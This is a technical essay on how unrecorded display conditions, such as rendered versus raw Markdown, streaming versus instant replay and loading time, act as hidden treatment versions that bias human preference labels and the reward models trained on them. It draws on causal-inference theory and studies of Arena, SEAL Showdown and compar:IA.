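Some researchers doubt that anyone could fully satisfy the consistency requirement. *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* says there is a strong argument that no exposure in epidemiology meets it in the strictest sense, because people can always find some variation. It recommends being explicit about which variations an estimate combines and how their effects may differ. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a 2025 review, uses a milder standard that allows versions to differ if the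 differences don't meaningfully affect the outcome. Under the first position, researchers should disclose when a dataset omits a display that changes votes, and under the second, such a display violates consistency.

*Inconsistent consistency* (Eisenberg-Guyot, Kezios and colleagues, 2025) also evaluated how applied epidemiological research uses the requirement that interventions be well defined. Sharon Schwartz co-wrote both this paper and the cycling example. Poor use of the requirement would be a reason to apply it better or rely on it less, but Ana would still give two labels to one text.

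In 2026, the epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman raised a broader challenge, telling the American Causal Inference Conference that Rubin's stable unit treatment value assumption is "mostly not necessary" for valid causal inference. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) endorsed much of her talk in *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez*. He lists the assumption's two parts as no interference between units and deterministic potential outcomes. Spiegelman and Gelman both say that researchers can now model interference directly and that real outcomes are partly random.

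Those replies don't address hidden versions, which Imbens and Rubin's second requirement excludes. An outcome can be random and still depend on the version. For example, a rater might choose y 80% of the time when the site renders it and 60% of the time when it doesn't. A reader objected under Gelman's post that consistency can fail even when potential outcomes are random. In the post, Gelman neither denies that unrecorded versions matter nor offers a way to handle them.

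Gelman is less sure about another of Spiegelman's claims, that adjusting for pre-treatment differences between people usually matters little. He thinks it can matter in social science, especially when effects vary a lot and the sample differs from the population. A chatbot company that learns from volunteers and then serves the general public could easily be in that position, but adjusting for who the volunteers are would not reveal what was on their screens.

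All of these positions fit the same facts about Ana. VanderWeele's split is the most useful for someone repairing a dataset, because it separates a label that belongs to another text from a label that belongs to an unrecorded display. In Pearl's model, the remedy for the second problem is to add the display as a variable.

### What can be mistaken for a hidden version

Votes can change for other reasons, and some of them look like the effect of an unrecorded display. A different comparison isolates each one:

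| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Hidden version | Keep the text, the rival and the raters, and change only the display. |
| Style in the text | Edit the length or formatting, and display both texts in the same way. |
| Who rates | Assign displays to raters at random, and see whether the difference disappears. |
| The other response | Keep y and both displays the same, and change the rival's text. |
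| Left or right position | Swap the sides, and check whether the dataset records them. |
| Disagreement between raters | Show several raters an identical screen. |
| No preference | Show one rater an identical screen again later. |

Raters who prefer long answers or lists are responding to the text. *Does style matter?* describes how LMSYS, which then ran Arena, tried in 2024 to separate this preference from the quality of the content. LMSYS added four quantities to the Bradley–Terry model: the length of an answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each quantity, it divided the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values. A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where the ratio is about 0.02, than between answers of 20 and 40, where it is about 0.33.

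Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for the other two. Adjusting for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to eleventh and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. LMSYS cautions that the analysis is observational and that longer answers may also be better. Either way, a program can count all four features in the stored string, so a reward model can learn their effects from it.

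Formatting is slightly more complicated, because the string doesn't determine whether the rater saw bold type or asterisks. The coefficient for bold type therefore applies to bold type as the site displayed it. If another site showed raw Markdown, extra asterisks might lose votes. Each site's labels could be consistent, and the problem would appear when someone combined them without recording which site each label came from.

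Differences between raters can be harder to separate from differences between displays. Knaeble and colleagues illustrate this with invented data on golfers playing a short hole. Golfers who use a putter for their second shot finish in two strokes or fewer 10% of the time, compared with 1% for those who use an iron. Better golfers may reach the green, and therefore putt, more often, but putts also tend to start closer to the hole. A golfer's skill exists before the first shot, so it is a background characteristic, or covariate. The position of the ball after that shot is a version of the treatment "putting".

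Whether a detail of a rating site comes before or after the site picks a response helps to classify it. A rater's slow internet connection exists before the site picks a response, and the delay it causes is part of how the response is displayed. People with slow connections might also be more patient, or live in places where people want different answers, so a difference in votes is better evidence about the effect of the delay if the site adds delays at random.

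L(x; y, y′) depends on the rival response y′, so y can beat a poor rival and lose to a good one without violating consistency. But the notation does not include how y′ is displayed. If y′ loads slowly for one rater and quickly for another, the two rows have the same texts but may have different potential outcomes.

Position is a borderline case because the side y appears on is part of its display. It is a hidden version only when nobody records it. Arena's regression codes the model on the left as 1 and the model on the right as −1, so its analysts know which side each answer was on. A dataset that stores only a "chosen" and a "rejected" response has lost that information.

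Raters can give different labels even when they see identical screens. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater's label can then be the correct potential outcome for that rater.

Ghafouri and colleagues focus mainly on people who have no settled preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that some respondents will answer a question even if they have no opinion on it, and that their answers vary almost randomly over time. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such inconsistency in two rating datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They propose repeating items, rewording them and randomizing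 their order to find out which answers reflect a stable preference.

Repeated items can mislead if the display changes between sessions. Suppose a rater chooses y with probability 0.9 when its Markdown is rendered and 0.1 when it is raw. If the display is chosen at random for each session, her overall probability is 0.5, and she will make the same choice twice only 50% of the time, the same rate as someone choosing at random. If both sessions use the same display, she will agree with herself 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A developer who removed inconsistent raters without checking the display would discard someone with clear preferences.

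The two problems can also occur together. A rater who prefers neither response may pick whichever one finished loading first. Her label then depends on the display, which makes the display a relevant version.

### Loading time on SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a leaderboard that adjusts for style and for one feature of the display. People chat with a model in Scale AI's app, and the app sometimes offers a comparison between the model's next answer and another model's. They can decline before seeing either answer. If they agree, both answers are written out at the same time, side by side, with the models' names hidden. They then choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad".

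The ranking model is an extended version of Bradley–Terry:

P(left preferred) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ₁ × token difference + γ₂ × Markdown difference + γ₃ × loading-time difference).

Each β is the strength of a language model, and each γ is the effect of one feature. Scale AI also includes a constant, which can account for a general preference for one side, and a term for the model that was already in the conversation.

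Anyone with the same tokenizer and Markdown parser can recompute the token and Markdown counts from the stored strings. But the same string can take two seconds to load on one occasion and twenty on another, so loading time is the only one of the three features that could differ between two rows with identical text.

Users preferred answers that were longer, had more formatting or took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may have taken a longer wait as a sign that the model was thinking more deeply, but says that unmeasured factors could also explain the pattern. Its report gives the direction of the loading-time effect but no coefficient or margin of error.

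Harder questions could produce this correlation even if nobody cared about the wait. Some models write out reasoning before they answer, which makes them slower. When Scale AI compared versions of Claude with and without this extended thinking, the thinking versions did better on difficult prompts but had little advantage on easier ones. If a model also thinks for longer about difficult prompts, its slowest answers will come where thinking helps most. The formula can't account for this because it has no term for difficulty and uses a single strength, β, for each model across all prompts. The loading-time coefficient may therefore reflect the benefit of thinking.

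Length is another possible explanation. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Longer answers usually take longer to finish. Scale AI adjusts for length, but its formula gives every additional token the same effect. If the real effect levels off or varies between kinds of question, the estimated effect of loading time can include part of the effect of length.

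Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second place to seventh when Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, but only to third when it adjusted for all three features. This may be because loading time partly stood in for length or formatting, but the adjustments also affected the other models, so we can't determine the reason from the changes in rank alone.

Even if timing affects which answer a user chooses, the reason might have nothing to do with how thorough an answer seems. Since both answers appear together, a user may read the faster one first, and the order of reading could affect the choice. A researcher would have to vary the timing of identical answers at random to measure the effect of the wait.

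Scale AI's ranking model has data on loading times. In a dataset that kept only the texts and votes, differences in loading time would create hidden versions of a response, and a reward model might attribute any effect of waiting to features that tend to accompany slow answers, such as length.

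## What labels estimate when the display is not recorded

Suppose 1,000 raters compare answer y with answer y′. The site renders y's Markdown for 800 of them, and 704 of those (88%) choose y. The other 200 see raw asterisks, and only 54 of them (27%) choose y. The dataset does not record the display, so it shows 758 votes for y out of 1,000, or 76%. That figure is a weighted average of the two rates and matches neither, but a reward model trained on these labels will fit it as if it depended only on the two texts.

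### A weighted average

The same arithmetic works for any number of displays. Let d stand for the way the site displays both responses, and keep the prompt fixed. Each rater saw the pair in one display, so adding up the votes display by display and dividing by the number of raters gives

P(L = 1 | y, y′) = sum over all d of P(d | y, y′) × P(L = 1 | y, y′, d).

The left side is the vote share in the dataset. On the right, P(d | y, y′) is the version mix, meaning the proportion of raters who saw this pair in display d, and the last factor is the share of those raters who chose y. In the example, 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.27 ≈ 0.76. The equation is a rule of probability, so it holds however the site picked the displays and whoever the raters were. For the same reason, it doesn't by itself show what caused the votes.

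In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) average in this way over hidden context, their term for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. Their examples include the rater's identity, the day of the week and the criterion the rater applied. A hidden version of a response also fits this definition.

### When the average has a causal meaning

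The share for each display comes only from the raters who saw that display. To treat it as the share that raters in general would give, a developer needs two conditions. Each label must be the one that the rater would give under the display they saw, which is VanderWeele's weaker form of consistency. Also, the pair and display that a rater received must carry no information about that rater's preferences. Under these conditions,

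P(L = 1 | y, y′) = sum over all d of P(d | y, y′) × P(L(y, y′, d) = 1),

where L(y, y′, d) is the label a rater would give if the site showed the pair in display d.

VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, interprets such averages as the result of a hypothetical trial. Each participant gets a version of the treatment, drawn at random from the versions that people with that treatment actually received. For labels, the trial would show every rater the same two texts and draw the display at random from the site's usual mix. Besides the two conditions above, VanderWeele requires that once the version is known, also knowing the treatment's name doesn't help predict the outcome. Labels meet this requirement if "version" covers everything on the screen, because the stored string can't influence a rater in any other way.

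VanderWeele and Hernán (2011) offer a less demanding interpretation in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*. They distinguish a "regime", a treatment in a particular version, from a "policy", a treatment together with whatever unknown rule decides the version. "Show y with its Markdown rendered" is a regime, and "show y on this site" is a policy. Researchers can estimate the effect of a policy without data on versions, even if the versions aren't random. If a site assigns pairs to raters at random, the vote share for a pair estimates what the share would be if every rater judged that pair in the display their own device would produce.

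Without random assignment, researchers have to adjust for anything that affects both which treatment people get and which version of it they get, even if it has no other influence on the outcome. VanderWeele and Hernán show why with an invented example of surgery in a population split evenly between two health plans. The chance of the outcome is 50% without surgery, 70% with surgeon 1 and 90% with surgeon 2. Under the first plan, 20% of people have surgery, and surgeon 1 performs 42% of the operations. Under the second, 60% have surgery, and surgeon 1 performs 72%.

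If everyone had surgery, surgeon 1 would operate on 57% of people and 78.6% would have the outcome, so the true effect of surgery is 28.6 percentage points. But three quarters of the people who actually have surgery belong to the second plan, where surgeon 1 is more common, so only 77.1% of them have the outcome. A simple comparison therefore gives 27.1 points. Comparing people within each plan and then averaging over the plans gives the correct 28.6, even if nobody recorded who operated. Wanis, Madenci and colleagues (2019) make the same point about choosing what to adjust for in a study of organ transplants, in *The meaning of confounding adjustment in the presence of multiple versions*.

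On a rating site, the rater's device could have the same role as the health plan. Suppose the site sends phone users more answers from a small, fast model, and phones also cut off more of each answer. The device then affects both which text a rater gets and how much of it is visible. A developer who knows each rater's device can remove the resulting bias by comparing votes within each device type and averaging over the types, as long as nothing else links the text to the display.

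VanderWeele warns that the hypothetical trial is hard to interpret if nobody knows what the versions were. Nobody could run such a trial, and it is hard to judge whether something else links the versions to the outcome. The meaning of the estimate also depends on which background facts the analysis holds fixed, since these can limit the possible versions. For example, an analysis restricted to one type of phone averages over fewer displays than an analysis of the whole site. Someone who downloads a preference dataset with no record of the rating screen has all of these problems.

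### Irrelevant displays and equal mixes

If the display doesn't affect the label, the vote share is the same in every display, so the average equals that share whatever the mix of displays. A pair that splits raters 60–40 in every display will also split them 60–40 in the dataset. Not recording the display then doesn't change what the labels estimate.

If the display affects preferences but every response gets the same mix of displays, the label estimates preference under that mix. This is a meaningful quantity, but the reward difference a developer infers from it is usually not the average of the differences under the separate displays.

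The opening example shows the discrepancy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 88% vote share for rendered Markdown corresponds to a reward difference of 2, and the 27% share for raw Markdown corresponds to −1. Changing the mix gives these results:

| Raters who see rendered Markdown | Votes for y | Inferred reward difference | Average of 2 and −1 under this mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88% | 2.00 | 2.0 |
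| 80% | 76% | 1.14 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 57% | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 0% | 27% | −1.00 | −1.0 |

With an even mix, the developer infers a reward difference of 0.30, although the mean of the two differences is 0.5, because the dataset averages votes and the vote share is not proportional to the reward difference. Raising the reward difference from 1 to 2 adds 15 percentage points to the vote share, but raising it from 5 to 6 adds less than half a point.

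A rare but terrible display can have little influence on the labels, because each rater casts only one vote, however bad the display is. Suppose y contains a table that looks good in 80% of displays, where y's reward is 1 higher than its rival's. In the other 20%, the table appears as an unreadable string and y's reward is 6 lower. On average, y's reward is 0.4 lower than its rival's, yet y wins 59% of the votes.

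Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training on such votes ranks responses by their Borda count, which here means a response's average probability of beating the other responses. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give every response its own score. If people gave numerical ratings instead, a model fitted to them by least squares would converge to each response's average utility. In the table's example, y wins the vote even though its rival has higher average utility.

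Neither ranking is obviously right. Counting votes keeps a few people with extreme ratings from overruling the majority, but it can hurt a minority badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose mostly wealthy users prefer not to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training removes the information, which helps most users slightly and harms the students who needed it. Similarly, if people whose screens don't render Markdown are only a fifth of the raters, a chatbot may learn to fill its answers with tables that they can't read.

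Votes from a mix of displays may also not fit any single set of rewards. For example, when the site renders Markdown, answer A's reward might be 2 higher than B's, and B's 2 higher than C's. When it doesn't, A's might be 1 lower than B's, and B's 1 lower than C's. If both answers in a pair always have the same display, and the two displays are equally common, A beats B 57% of the time and B beats C equally often. Each of these win rates implies a reward difference of 0.30. Together they imply a difference of 0.60 between A and C, which predicts that A will beat C 65% of the time. But the actual difference between A and C is 4 with Markdown rendered and −2 without, so A beats C only 55% of the time. A reward model that gives each answer a single reward can't match all three win rates, however long it trains.

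Even a perfect estimate for one mix may be wrong for another. A developer whose app never renders Markdown should expect y to win 27% of the time, although the dataset gives 76%. Hernán and VanderWeele discuss this problem in *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) for treatments such as "prevention of obesity", which people can carry out in many ways. The effect depends on how common each way is in the population studied, so it may not apply to a population with different habits. Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues illustrate this with breastfeeding in *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2020). Some mothers who start stop within weeks and others continue for three months, so the average effect of "starting breastfeeding" on a baby's weight depends on how many do each. Goetghebeur and colleagues conclude that a causal interpretation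 of such an average applies only where the distribution of versions is the same.

### Version confounding

The problem is more serious when some responses get worse displays than others. Suppose raters choose A over B 60% of the time when the site displays both the same way, a reward difference of 0.41. Now suppose a poorer display lowers A's reward by 1.18. Chen's compar:IA data imply a gap of this size, since identical text won 57% of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. If B keeps the better display, the difference becomes 0.41 − 1.18 = −0.77, and A wins only 32% of the time.

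If the site shows A poorly in a proportion q of comparisons and always shows B well, A's share of the votes is

0.60 × (1 − q) + 0.32 × q.

A's share falls to 50% when q is about 0.35. The dataset then shows a tie, although raters prefer A when both answers look alike. If q is 0.5, A's share is 46%, and B appears to be the better answer.

The distortion comes almost entirely from treating the two answers differently. Suppose the site also shows B poorly in 35% of comparisons, independently of how it shows A, and the poorer display lowers B's score by the same 1.18. The comparisons where only A looks worse then nearly cancel out those where only B does, and A wins 59% of the votes, close to the original 60%.

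How a response is displayed can be linked to the response itself for ordinary reasons. A site may save money by replaying stored answers, but it has none yet for a newly added model, so that model's answers will all appear gradually. Raters wait longer for answers from slow models. A small window cuts off long answers more often than short ones.

Randomization would not fully solve the problem of cut-off answers. VanderWeele and Hernán use "treatment-version confounding" for cases in which something else affects both the treatment and its version, as the health plan did. Randomly choosing which text a rater gets eliminates this confounding, but longer answers will still be cut off more often because their length causes the cut-off. With random assignment, the tie between A and B would correctly estimate what happens when this site shows A against B, and would be wrong only as an estimate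 of which text people prefer when both are displayed the same way.

A developer could reasonably use the tie if the site will stay exactly as it is, but not if they plan to fix the display, because A would then be the better choice. VanderWeele and Hernán similarly warn that a medical treatment can beat the control on average under current practice because doctors rarely use a version of the control that would do better than the treatment if everyone received it.

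If A is typical of a chatbot that writes tables and B is typical of one that doesn't, the reward model can fit the votes by giving tables a lower score. The next chatbot then learns from that score to avoid tables, even though the problem was how the site delivered answers with tables. Without a record of displays, a developer can still do a simple sensitivity analysis by calculating how unequal the mix would have to be to change a conclusion, as with the 35% above.

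### More labels and held-out tests

More votes from the same site make the estimate more precise, but they don't bring it closer to the preference for A under equal displays. Suppose the site shows A poorly in 35% of comparisons. With 100 votes, a 95% confidence interval around the expected 50% runs from about 40% to 60%, so a developer could still suspect that raters prefer A. With 10,000 votes, it runs from about 49% to 51%, and the developer will be confident that the answers are equally good.

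Asking several raters about each pair and keeping the majority's choice is the usual remedy for careless raters, but it can make errors caused by the display more likely. Suppose the site shows A poorly half the time, so A gets 46% of the votes on average. The majority then favours A only about 20% of the time with 101 raters, and less than 1% of the time with 1,001.

Developers normally test a reward model on held-out labels, which they set aside before training. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs for which the model gives the higher score to the response the rater chose. If the held-out labels come from the same site, they have the same version mix and therefore the same bias. With A shown poorly half the time, two reward models would get these results on votes between A and B:

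| Reward model | Accuracy on votes from the same site | Accuracy on votes with equal displays |
|---|---|---|
| Scores A higher | 46% | 60% |
| Scores B higher | 54% | 40% |

A developer who picks the model with the higher held-out accuracy will pick the one that misjudges the texts.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment with truthfulness and instruction-following shows that a test that repeats the training conditions can understate how much accuracy falls when those conditions change. As the correlation between the two features in the training data grew, accuracy fell by nearly 7 percentage points on test pairs that did not follow it, but only from 69.3% to 67.6% on new pairs that did. The experiment varied the texts and had no displays, but such a test has the same weakness when the displays vary.

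Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected the conflict between the two aims without data on which labels came from which group. It might similarly warn of display effects by giving a wide range to a response that people like in one display and dislike in another. But a wide range wouldn't show that the display was responsible, and a response always shown in the same poor display might get a narrow range around a score that is too low.

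### Latent sufficiency

A reward model has to score texts that nobody has rated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar justify this with an assumption they call latent sufficiency. There must be a function g that turns a prompt and response into a set of features, such as topic, correctness and length, and these features must be enough to determine the reward. In simplified notation,

R(x, y) = R(z), where z = g(x, y).

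Combined with consistency, unconfoundedness and some chance of seeing every combination of features, this leads to their Proposition 2, which is that the vote share for a new pair equals the share for earlier pairs with the same features. If raters have judged many short, correct answers about baking, a developer can use those votes to predict how a new one will do.

Suppose raters give y a reward of 3 when its Markdown is rendered and 2 when it isn't. No function of the text can return both numbers, as with Ana's two labels, so latent sufficiency fails whatever features g computes. The developer would have to add d as an input.

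Predictions can then fail even for texts that raters would consider equivalent. Suppose A and another answer, A2, share every feature that raters care about, and each would beat B 60% of the time in the better display. The site always shows A2 in the better display but shows A in the worse one half the time. A2 gets 60% of the votes against B and A gets 46%, although Proposition 2 implies that the shares should be equal. A reward model can fit the gap only by using some feature that raters don't care about, such as A's opening greeting.

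Text features can still predict votes well if every response gets the same mix of displays, because each pair then has one average vote share for that mix. They can also predict votes well when the text determines the display. If a site cuts every answer off at 2,000 characters, an answer's length determines whether the rater could see its ending. A reward model might predict that site's votes very accurately by giving long answers low scores, but those scores would be wrong on a site that shows the whole answer.

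### Randomly corrupted labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) studied a simpler fault, in which some labels are reversed. Wu took 160,800 training pairs from a public Anthropic dataset and randomly swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model, one based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and one on Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), and tested them on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

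Wu measured both accuracy and the reward margin, which is the average amount by which a model scores the preferred response above the rejected one. According to a curve fitted to the results, swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, and swapping 32.6% halved it for Gemma. Accuracy hardly changed at first. For DeBERTa, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With half the labels swapped, which makes them random, it fell by 17.4 points, to about chance.

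The Bradley–Terry model helps explain why the margin falls first. If a proportion s of labels is swapped at random, a true vote share p becomes

p + s × (1 − 2p).

If 73% of labels favor one response, swapping 10% of the labels at random lowers that share to 68%, and swapping 30% lowers it to 59%. The implied reward difference shrinks from 1 to 0.78 and 0.37, respectively. But the share stays on the same side of 50% as long as fewer than half the labels are swapped. Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher score, so these swaps would not reduce it with unlimited data, though they make the order harder to learn when data is limited.

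Hidden versions with unequal mixes can push a response's share across 50%, as when A's fell from 60% to 46%. They also affect some kinds of response more than others, so the errors don't cancel out over a large dataset. Wu's test labels didn't contain the added swaps, but a site with unrecorded displays would normally test its reward model on labels with the same fault as the training labels, so accuracy would be even less informative.

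A second part of the experiment is closer to the effect of hidden versions, because display effects change the winner mainly in close comparisons. A penalty of 1.18 reverses a lead of 0.41 but only reduces a lead of 3 from 95% of the votes to 86%. Wu reversed either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. DeBERTa changed its preference on 40% of test pairs when the close pairs were reversed, 23% when the clear ones were reversed, and 20% when the same number of pairs were reversed at random. Errors in close comparisons were therefore much more harmful than the same number of random errors, though Wu reversed every selected pair, whereas a display effect would reverse only some.

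Wu also checked whether the corrupted models could still pick good answers. A chatbot wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and Wu took the answer that each reward model scored highest from sets of increasing size. The model trained on the original labels then scored these picks. With half the labels swapped, the pick from 64 answers was no better than one chosen at random, but the corrupted model's own scores for its picks kept rising as the sets grew. A reward model's own scores are therefore poor evidence that its labels were sound.

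These results come from two small models and one dataset. Wu notes that larger models may tolerate more corruption, and that the dataset already had an estimated 10% to 15% noise before the swaps. Statistical tests could detect even 10% corruption by comparing several corrupted models with several clean ones, but most developers have no clean set of labels to compare with. For hidden versions, a clean set would be labels for the same pairs, collected with both responses displayed in the same known way.

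## Identical answers streamed or shown at once

In the spring of 2026, a cost-saving measure and a bug led compar:IA to collect votes on the same answers in two displays. From 16 March, the site stored answers in a cache so that it could reuse them instead of paying a model to write new ones. Reused answers appeared almost at once, while new ones streamed, appearing gradually as the model wrote them. Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng analysed the votes up to 18 May.

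The votes favored the slower answers. The site's designers had expected that speed, if it mattered, would help, and Termignon and colleagues wrote that visitors might see faster answers as more fluent or reliable.

### The random draw

The cache covered only the first answer in a conversation. It stored answers by model name and opening prompt, kept up to five per entry, and dropped an entry after 48 hours without use. When a visitor sent an opening prompt, the site decided at random, separately for each of the two models, whether to check the cache, with a fixed probability of doing so. If it checked and found stored answers from that model to that prompt, it replayed one of them. Otherwise the model wrote a new one.

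The developers meant replays to look like streaming. Their code cut a longer answer into about fifteen pieces and paused for 0.2 seconds after each. But until the developers fixed the fault in October, the server ended a pause whenever the other model produced text. The median replay therefore took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new answer to the same set of prompts. The replay didn't get a head start, because the site shows the two answers only once both models have begun. A visitor would usually see one complete answer beside another that was still growing.

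The draw mattered only for prompts that came up repeatedly. The published data mark the replays but not the new answers that the site might have replaced with a replay, so Chen's team worked out from the logs which answers were eligible. They found 11,699, of which 65% were replays. Many of the prompts were short, common questions, such as what the capital of France is, and others were exercises that visitors pasted in word for word. The ten most common prompts accounted for 62% of the eligible answers, although no prompt accounted for more than about 6% of the votes in the main analysis. The typical eligible prompt had about 44 characters, compared with about 120 across the site, so the results may not carry over to long or unusual questions.

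Some prompts and models had more replays than others, so a fair comparison has to use answers from the same model to the same prompt. Within those groups, whether an answer was replayed was almost unrelated to the time of day, the visitor's experience or the side of the screen. Replayed answers were 1.3% longer. On this site, an answer 2.7 times as long as its rival wins about 14 percentage points more often, so an extra 1.3% would add roughly 0.2 points.

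### The votes

A decisive vote picks one answer instead of declaring a tie. In the 474 decisive votes between a replay and a new answer, the replay won 22%. That figure mixes different prompts and models. The main estimate comes from a regression on all 1,005 decisive votes in conversations with at least one eligible answer:

W = β × (R_left − R_right) + adjustments for the week, prompt and pair of models + error.

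W is 1 if the left answer won and 0 if the right one did. Each R is 1 for a replay and 0 for a new answer, so β is the change in an answer's chance of winning when the site replays it. The estimate is −25.8 percentage points (standard error 4.4, 95% confidence interval about −34 to −17). For the 363 of these votes in which both answers were eligible, and the site had therefore made a draw for each side, the estimate is −30.3 points (standard error 5.6).

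Two answers by one model to one prompt can still differ in wording, so Chen's team looked for stored texts that visitors had judged in both displays. They found 265 texts with decisive votes in each display, cast by 445 visitors over 310 streamed appearances and 334 replays shown at once. With each text weighted equally, the texts won an average of 57% of their decisive votes when streamed and 29% when shown at once, a difference of 27.3 points (standard error 3.7).

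The two displays clearly fail the substitution test for these raters. They are not hidden versions in the published data, which flag every replay.

### The reasons voters gave

Visitors could attach tags such as "complete" or "incorrect" to their votes. When the site replayed a text instead of streaming it, voters were 23.2 points less likely to call that same text complete, relative to its rival. They were 12.2 points more likely to call it superficial and 7.0 points more likely to call it incorrect. The standard errors are between 2.1 and 3.5 points. Voters tagged only about 6% of answers "incorrect", so 7 points is a large change.

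The text had the same facts and omissions in both displays. A developer reading the tags to find out why an answer lost would look for mistakes in the text, and nothing in the tags would point to the display. Asking raters to explain themselves would have made the wrong diagnosis more convincing. A model trained to predict "incorrect" from the text would have the same problem.

The tags don't prove that voters believed the text contained an error. Voters chose them along with the vote, so some may have picked a winner first and a reason afterwards. Chen's team suggests asking people how likely a specific, checkable claim is to be true before they give an overall verdict.

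### What else could explain the gap

Comparing a text with itself rules out differences in content, since a clumsy list or a factual error would appear in both displays. Reasoning models are a partial exception, because the site also shows their reasoning in a panel above the answer. About 28% of the texts came with reasoning, and for 88% of those the reasoning was the same length every time.

But different kinds of people may have voted each time. A model has to write an answer before the site can replay it, so the replay normally came later, by a median of 0.9 hours. For example, a teacher might try a prompt and then give it to a class. The random draw guards against this because it set the display for people who had sent the same prompt, and it gives a similar penalty. The team also narrowed the identical-text comparison to 44 texts whose display was set by the draw every time they appeared.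 The gap was 28.2 points, though with so few texts the standard error rose to 9.1.

Stored answers can also go out of date, most obviously when someone asks for today's date. Leaving out prompts that depend on the date or on current events lowers the main estimate only from 25.8 to 24.7 points. Stronger opponents don't explain the replayed texts' losses either. The gap for identical text is 30.2 points after adjusting for the opposing model, the length of its answer and whether that answer was a replay.

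Ties are harder to handle because the display could affect who casts a decisive vote. Replays made no detectable difference to whether people voted, but among those who did, a tie was 9.8 points less likely when exactly one answer was a replay, against an average tie rate of 36.1%. Some people who voted against a replay might therefore have called a tie if both answers had streamed. Counting a tie as half a win keeps those people in the analysis and gives a penalty of 15.9 points (standard error 2.3), which is smaller than the headline figure but still large.

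A replay might also look bad only because the answer next to it is visibly being written. Thumbs-ups can help test this because visitors can give them to a single answer. When both answers were new, each got a thumbs-up 5.6% of the time. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a replay beside a new answer and 1.4 points lower for a replay beside another replay. So people liked replays less even when neither answer was being written on screen, but about half of the drop in thumbs-ups depended on how the site displayed the other answer.

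### Slow answers on busy days

Visitors had to wait for the new answer to finish, and they may have favoured whichever answer finished last. A second study in the same paper tests this possibility with answers that all streamed but took different amounts of time. Until October 2026, one slow model provider could delay every visitor's requests on compar:IA, and the load on each provider changed from day to day. The study covers 324,029 conversations between February 2025 and May 2026, in which the median answer took 20 seconds.

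Chen's team first measured how much longer each answer took than usual for that model, month and length of text. Some kinds of text take longer to produce, so this delay could still depend on the question. The team therefore predicted each delay from the same model's delays for other visitors that day, which the visitor's question can't have caused, and used only the predicted part.

In the 80,205 decisive votes, visitors showed no detectable preference for the answer that finished last. Doubling the time an answer took changed its chance of winning by about −2 points (95% interval −5.4 to +1.4), so a large benefit from waiting is unlikely, but a modest loss is quite possible. When the analysis ignored which model was on which side, the loss was larger and just distinguishable from zero. These results make it less likely that waiting itself explains why users of Scale AI's leaderboard tended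 to choose answers that loaded slowly.

This study does not hold the text fixed. Answers were no shorter on busy days, but reasoning models wrote somewhat less reasoning.

Each doubling of the first wait did lower the chance that a visitor asked a second question, by about 1.3 percentage points from an average of 23.1%, and most of the drop came in the slowest fifth of conversations. Votes don't capture this effect because they compare two answers, and the delay affects both. In a similar analysis of 4.4 million ChatGPT replies, people were also less likely to continue after a slow one.

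### A pause before the first word

A laboratory experiment did find a benefit from waiting. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, randomly assigned American adults to a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before showing its first word, then displayed text at 25 tokens a second in every condition. The analysis covers 240 people, who each completed three tasks with the chatbot's help, such as inventing a slogan or advising a colleague, and then rated its answers overall.

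On a seven-point scale, the average rating for thoughtfulness was 5.76 after 2-second pauses, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9, and no other pair of delays differed reliably. The pause had no detectable effect on the other five ratings, which included clarity and trust. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Others suspected a technical problem, especially at 20 seconds.

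Participants wrote their own prompts and the model answered them live, so they weren't rating identical text. Random assignment should make the answers similar on average, unless the pause changed what people asked for. Twelve participants said they adapted to the delay. One put as much as possible into the prompt to avoid another wait, and a fuller prompt may well get a better answer. The experiment therefore measures the whole effect of a pause, including any effect that comes from changes in the answers' text.

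The exclusions are another weakness. Tan and colleagues removed 63 people whose median delay was more than 20% longer than the assigned delay. That rule allowed up to 0.4 seconds of extra delay in the 2-second group and 4 seconds in the 20-second group, so it may have removed different kinds of people from each group.

The findings would conflict if response time were a single quantity, but each study changed a different part of it:

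| Study | Before the first word | While the text appears | Same text in each display? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
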